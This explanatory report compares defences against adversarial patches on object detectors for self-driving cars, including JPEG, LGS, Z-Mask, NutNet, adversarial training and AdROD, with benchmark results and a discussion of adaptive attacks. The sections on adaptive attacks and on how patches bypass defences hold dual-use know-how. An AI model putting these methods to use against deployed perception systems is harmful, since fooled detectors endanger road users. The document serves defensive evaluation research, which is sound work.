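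A defence can shrink the fall in mAP under attack by lowering benign mAP, so a smaller fall does not by itself show that the defence helps. In the extreme case, a defence that blanked out every image would eliminate the fall, because mAP would be zero with or without the patch. A milder version of this problem occurred in one of Armory's later tests, which used a colour-only detector and 25 images. Compression shrank the fall in mAP under Robust DPatch from 42 points to 20, but only nine points of that reduction came from higher adversarial mAP (up from 32% to 41%). The other 13 came from lower benign mAP (down from 74% to 61%).

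Whether a gain is worth its cost depends on how often the car meets a patch. If a share q of scenes contains one, the defence pays off on average when

q × gain > (1 − q) × cost, or q > cost / (cost + gain)

For the depth detector under Adversarial Patch, q has to exceed 1/8 (12.5%), and in the 25-image test it has to exceed 13/22 (59%). These thresholds are only a rough guide, since mAP over a mixture of scenes isn't simply the average of the separate mAPs, and an attacker may choose the moment when a missed detection does most harm. Still, almost no real street contains an adversarial patch, so even a small loss of mAP on scenes without one matters.

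### When the defence lowers both scores

On the 20 street-level images, the colour-only detector had a lower mAP with compression than with no defence, whether or not it was under attack. Its benign mAP fell from 79% to 74%, and its mAP under Robust DPatch fell from 72% to 64%. Compression slightly reduced the number of false boxes under attack, from 4.8 to 4.0 per image, but the true positive rate also fell, from 65% to 60%.

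The result is typical. On four of Armory's other image sets, compression also lowered both scores of a colour-only detector tested against Robust DPatch. On a fifth, the 25-image set above, only benign mAP fell. Both scores also fell in Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, which measure object tracking in video.

The four mAP scores can still be misleading. In another of the later tests, which used colour and depth, compression raised benign mAP from 78% to 82% but lowered mAP under Adversarial Patch from 20% to 5%. Yet with compression the attacked detector found more of the real objects (46%, up from 30%) and reported fewer false boxes (79 per image, down from 93). The remaining false boxes probably had higher confidence scores than the correct ones. A tester who looked only at mAP would conclude that compression had made the attack more effective, so the error rates belong next to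 the four scores.

### How defences work

The simplest defences, such as JPEG compression, filter the whole input image. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) smooths only the areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they do in many patches. Lettering and railings have sharp edges too, so a filter like this can damage useful detail.

A second family of defences tries to find the patch and mask it, usually by painting it black or grey. SAC, the defence from *Segment and Complete*, trains a separate network to outline patches. Z-Mask looks for unusually strong activity inside the detector's layers. NutNet trains a network to reproduce only clean images, then masks the parts of a new image that it reproduces badly. Masking can't restore what the patch covers, so a large patch on a pedestrian still hides much of the pedestrian.

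Adversarial training changes the detector itself by showing it attacked images with the correct answers. In mathematical form, the engineer looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

In adversarial training, the inner step finds the change δ to image x that most increases the detector's loss L, within set limits. The outer step adjusts the detector's weights to reduce that loss. The training adds no delay when the car is driving, but the detector may learn to resist only the kind of patch used in training.

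Li, Zhu and colleagues (*PBCAT*, 2025) tried to make the training more general. They placed a small patch at a random position in each object's box, because a fixed position would reveal where the box should be. They split the patch into squares, kept the half of the squares to which the loss was most sensitive, and added a barely visible change to the whole image. Enlarging the patches had made the detector much less robust, perhaps because big patches destroyed too much of each object. A Faster R-CNN trained with the combined method had an AP of 60.2% and 56.4% against two attacks that cover a person's clothes with a pattern, although it had not been trained on such clothes.

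The fourth approach varies the model at run time, so that the attacker can't know exactly which detector will process the next frame. AdROD, described below, does this.

### Defences on CARLA-GeAR's billboards

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) used CARLA-GeAR's matched scenes to test Z-Mask and LGS in ten attack situations. The table shows average changes in mAP, calculated from their figures, relative to the undefended detector on scenes without a patch.

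| Condition | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, no defence | −0.2 points | −0.7 points |
| Patch, Z-Mask | −0.3 points | −0.6 points |
| Patch, LGS | −1.1 points | −2.0 points |

Z-Mask made almost no difference on average, and LGS did more harm than the patches. But the patches had barely lowered mAP, so there was little for a defence to recover. Z-Mask clearly helped where a patch did obvious damage. On one billboard, a patch increased the error of AdaBins, a network that estimates distance from a single image, by 4.93 metres without Z-Mask and by only 0.07 metres with it.

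It is unclear how much LGS lowers detection scores on clean scenes. For both object detectors, the published clean scores with LGS are identical to those with Z-Mask in all ten situations. This is unlikely for two such different methods and may be a copying error.

Nesti and colleagues also measured how well Z-Mask could tell patched images from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Faster R-CNN on the sixth billboard scene, Z-Mask scored 1.00, but adding it lowered mAP on the patched images from 23.4% to 22.8%. With no patch, mAP was 24.0%.

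### A benchmark of eleven defences

A much larger comparison shows the same gap between spotting a patch and undoing its effect. In a benchmark presented at ICCV 2025, Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences against 13 patch attacks on 11 detectors. They made 94 patches and applied each to 1,000 photographs. The table gives the average AP for people, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, for some of the defences.

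| Defence | No patch | Patches that hide people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 30.7% |
| NutNet | 89.4% | 76.5% |
| PAD | 91.4% | 76.1% |
| NAPGuard | 92.7% | 75.9% |
| LGS | 86.6% | 71.6% |
| SAC | 92.7% | 60.9% |
| Z-Mask | 91.0% | 56.7% |

NutNet has the highest AP under attack, but NAPGuard is within a point of it and loses almost nothing on clean images, where NutNet loses three points. NutNet's lowest AP for any detector and patch was 55.8%, compared with 46.9% for NAPGuard. This difference matters because an attacker who can choose the patch will look for the worst case. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for driving.

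Some earlier studies scored defences only by how accurately they located the patch, but Zheng and colleagues found that this is a poor guide to how much a defence raises AP. Against Thys and colleagues' patch, NAPGuard's masks had an IoU of 65% with the real patches and NutNet's had 21%, yet the two defences raised AP by 40 and 38 points respectively. Larger patches were easier to locate but left the detector with a lower AP after masking.

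They therefore recommend judging a defence by the AP of the attacked object, which closely tracked the attack success rate, their measure of how well a defence worked. This is not very surprising, because both measures depend on whether the detector finds the person. The recommendation is still sound, since the purpose of the defence is to get the person detected.

The defences also worked poorly against patches unlike those they had been built for. With SAC, the detector's AP was 4.2% against one unfamiliar clothing pattern. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own collection, which didn't include that pattern, AP rose to 71.3%.

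### Why the attacker must know about the defence

Most of these scores come from patches optimised against an undefended detector. They show that the defence stops existing patches, but an attacker who learns of the defence can design a new one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built with knowledge of the defence, after the defence is completely specified, and limited only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, they need to test it against a new adaptive attack.

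Adaptive attacks are easy to run badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the researchers conclude that testers must tailor the attack to each defence and can't automate the process.

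Patch defences have the same weakness. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass many of them, and that SAC was among the easiest to bypass. Defences held up better if they used complex or random models, or if they targeted a property most patches need to work. PAD was among the more robust, but this may partly reflect a weaker attack, because Zheng and colleagues could not calculate gradients through the large segmentation model it relies on and had to attack it indirectly.

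Armory's tables give no defended score for the colour-only detector under Adversarial Patch, the stronger attack, because the JPEG step isn't fully differentiable. This is an obstacle for the test software, but it doesn't make the detector safe, since an attacker could try an approximate gradient, as Xu and colleagues did for CARLA's renderer. Nesti and colleagues left defence-aware attacks out of their comparison, so even a large gain from Z-Mask would have been provisional.

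### AdROD: ten detectors instead of one

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) presents a defence for driving and tests it against adaptive attacks. For each frame, a small network turns random numbers into slight changes to the weights of a YOLO detector, producing ten versions. Each version also receives the image with its pixels shuffled within 4 by 4 blocks, in an order set by the same random numbers, and has been trained to read images shuffled that way. A patch made for the original detector is unlikely to fool all ten versions.

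Combining ten detectors' outputs also combines their false boxes, so AdROD keeps a low-confidence box only if the detectors disagree strongly about it. Strong disagreement is more common for an attacked object than for an ordinary false alarm.

The table compares AdROD with two other defences. The first four rows give attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Test | No defence | JPEG | Adversarial training on stop signs | AdROD |
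|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 72.8% | 75.1% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Person | 68.5% | 67.4% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Traffic light | 72.9% | 76.5% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Car | 91.3% | 89.5% | 61.4% | 24.7% |
| Benign mAP50 | 56.2% | 53.7% | 53.9% | 54.1% |

Adversarial training matched AdROD on stop signs, the object used in training, but gave almost no protection when the object was a person. AdROD worked on all four objects, though it lowered benign mAP by about two points. In an outside security challenge that used a printed patch and a wide-angle camera, AdROD reduced the attack's success rate from 75.9% to 31.0%.

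In the adaptive tests, the attacker knew everything except the random numbers used while driving. The highest success rate on stop signs was 25.7%, compared with 19.5% for the ordinary attack, and came from optimising the patch on the original detector and two generated versions. With ten versions, the success rate was only 15.3%, but that patch hid the sign from even the undefended detector in only 22.2% of cases. The optimisation had evidently not produced a strong patch, so a better optimiser might exceed 25.7%.

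Wu and colleagues also tested AdROD in CARLA, on a car that had to stop at a patched stop sign. With AdROD, the car stopped every time at speeds up to 40 km/h, while the undefended car missed many stops at the top speed. Running ten detectors takes about 13 times as long as running one, and cuts the rate to 5.4 frames per second on a small onboard computer. A second version of AdROD starts the extra detectors only when a tracked object vanishes for three frames. It processes frames at nearly full speed the rest of the time, but the car occasionally missed a stop at 40 km/h.

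AdROD defends only against attacks on real objects, not against patches that create false ones. Wu and colleagues report mAP only for clean images, and their success rate doesn't count false boxes. Adversarial mAP, which they don't report, could reveal whether a patch made some of the ten detectors report extra objects.
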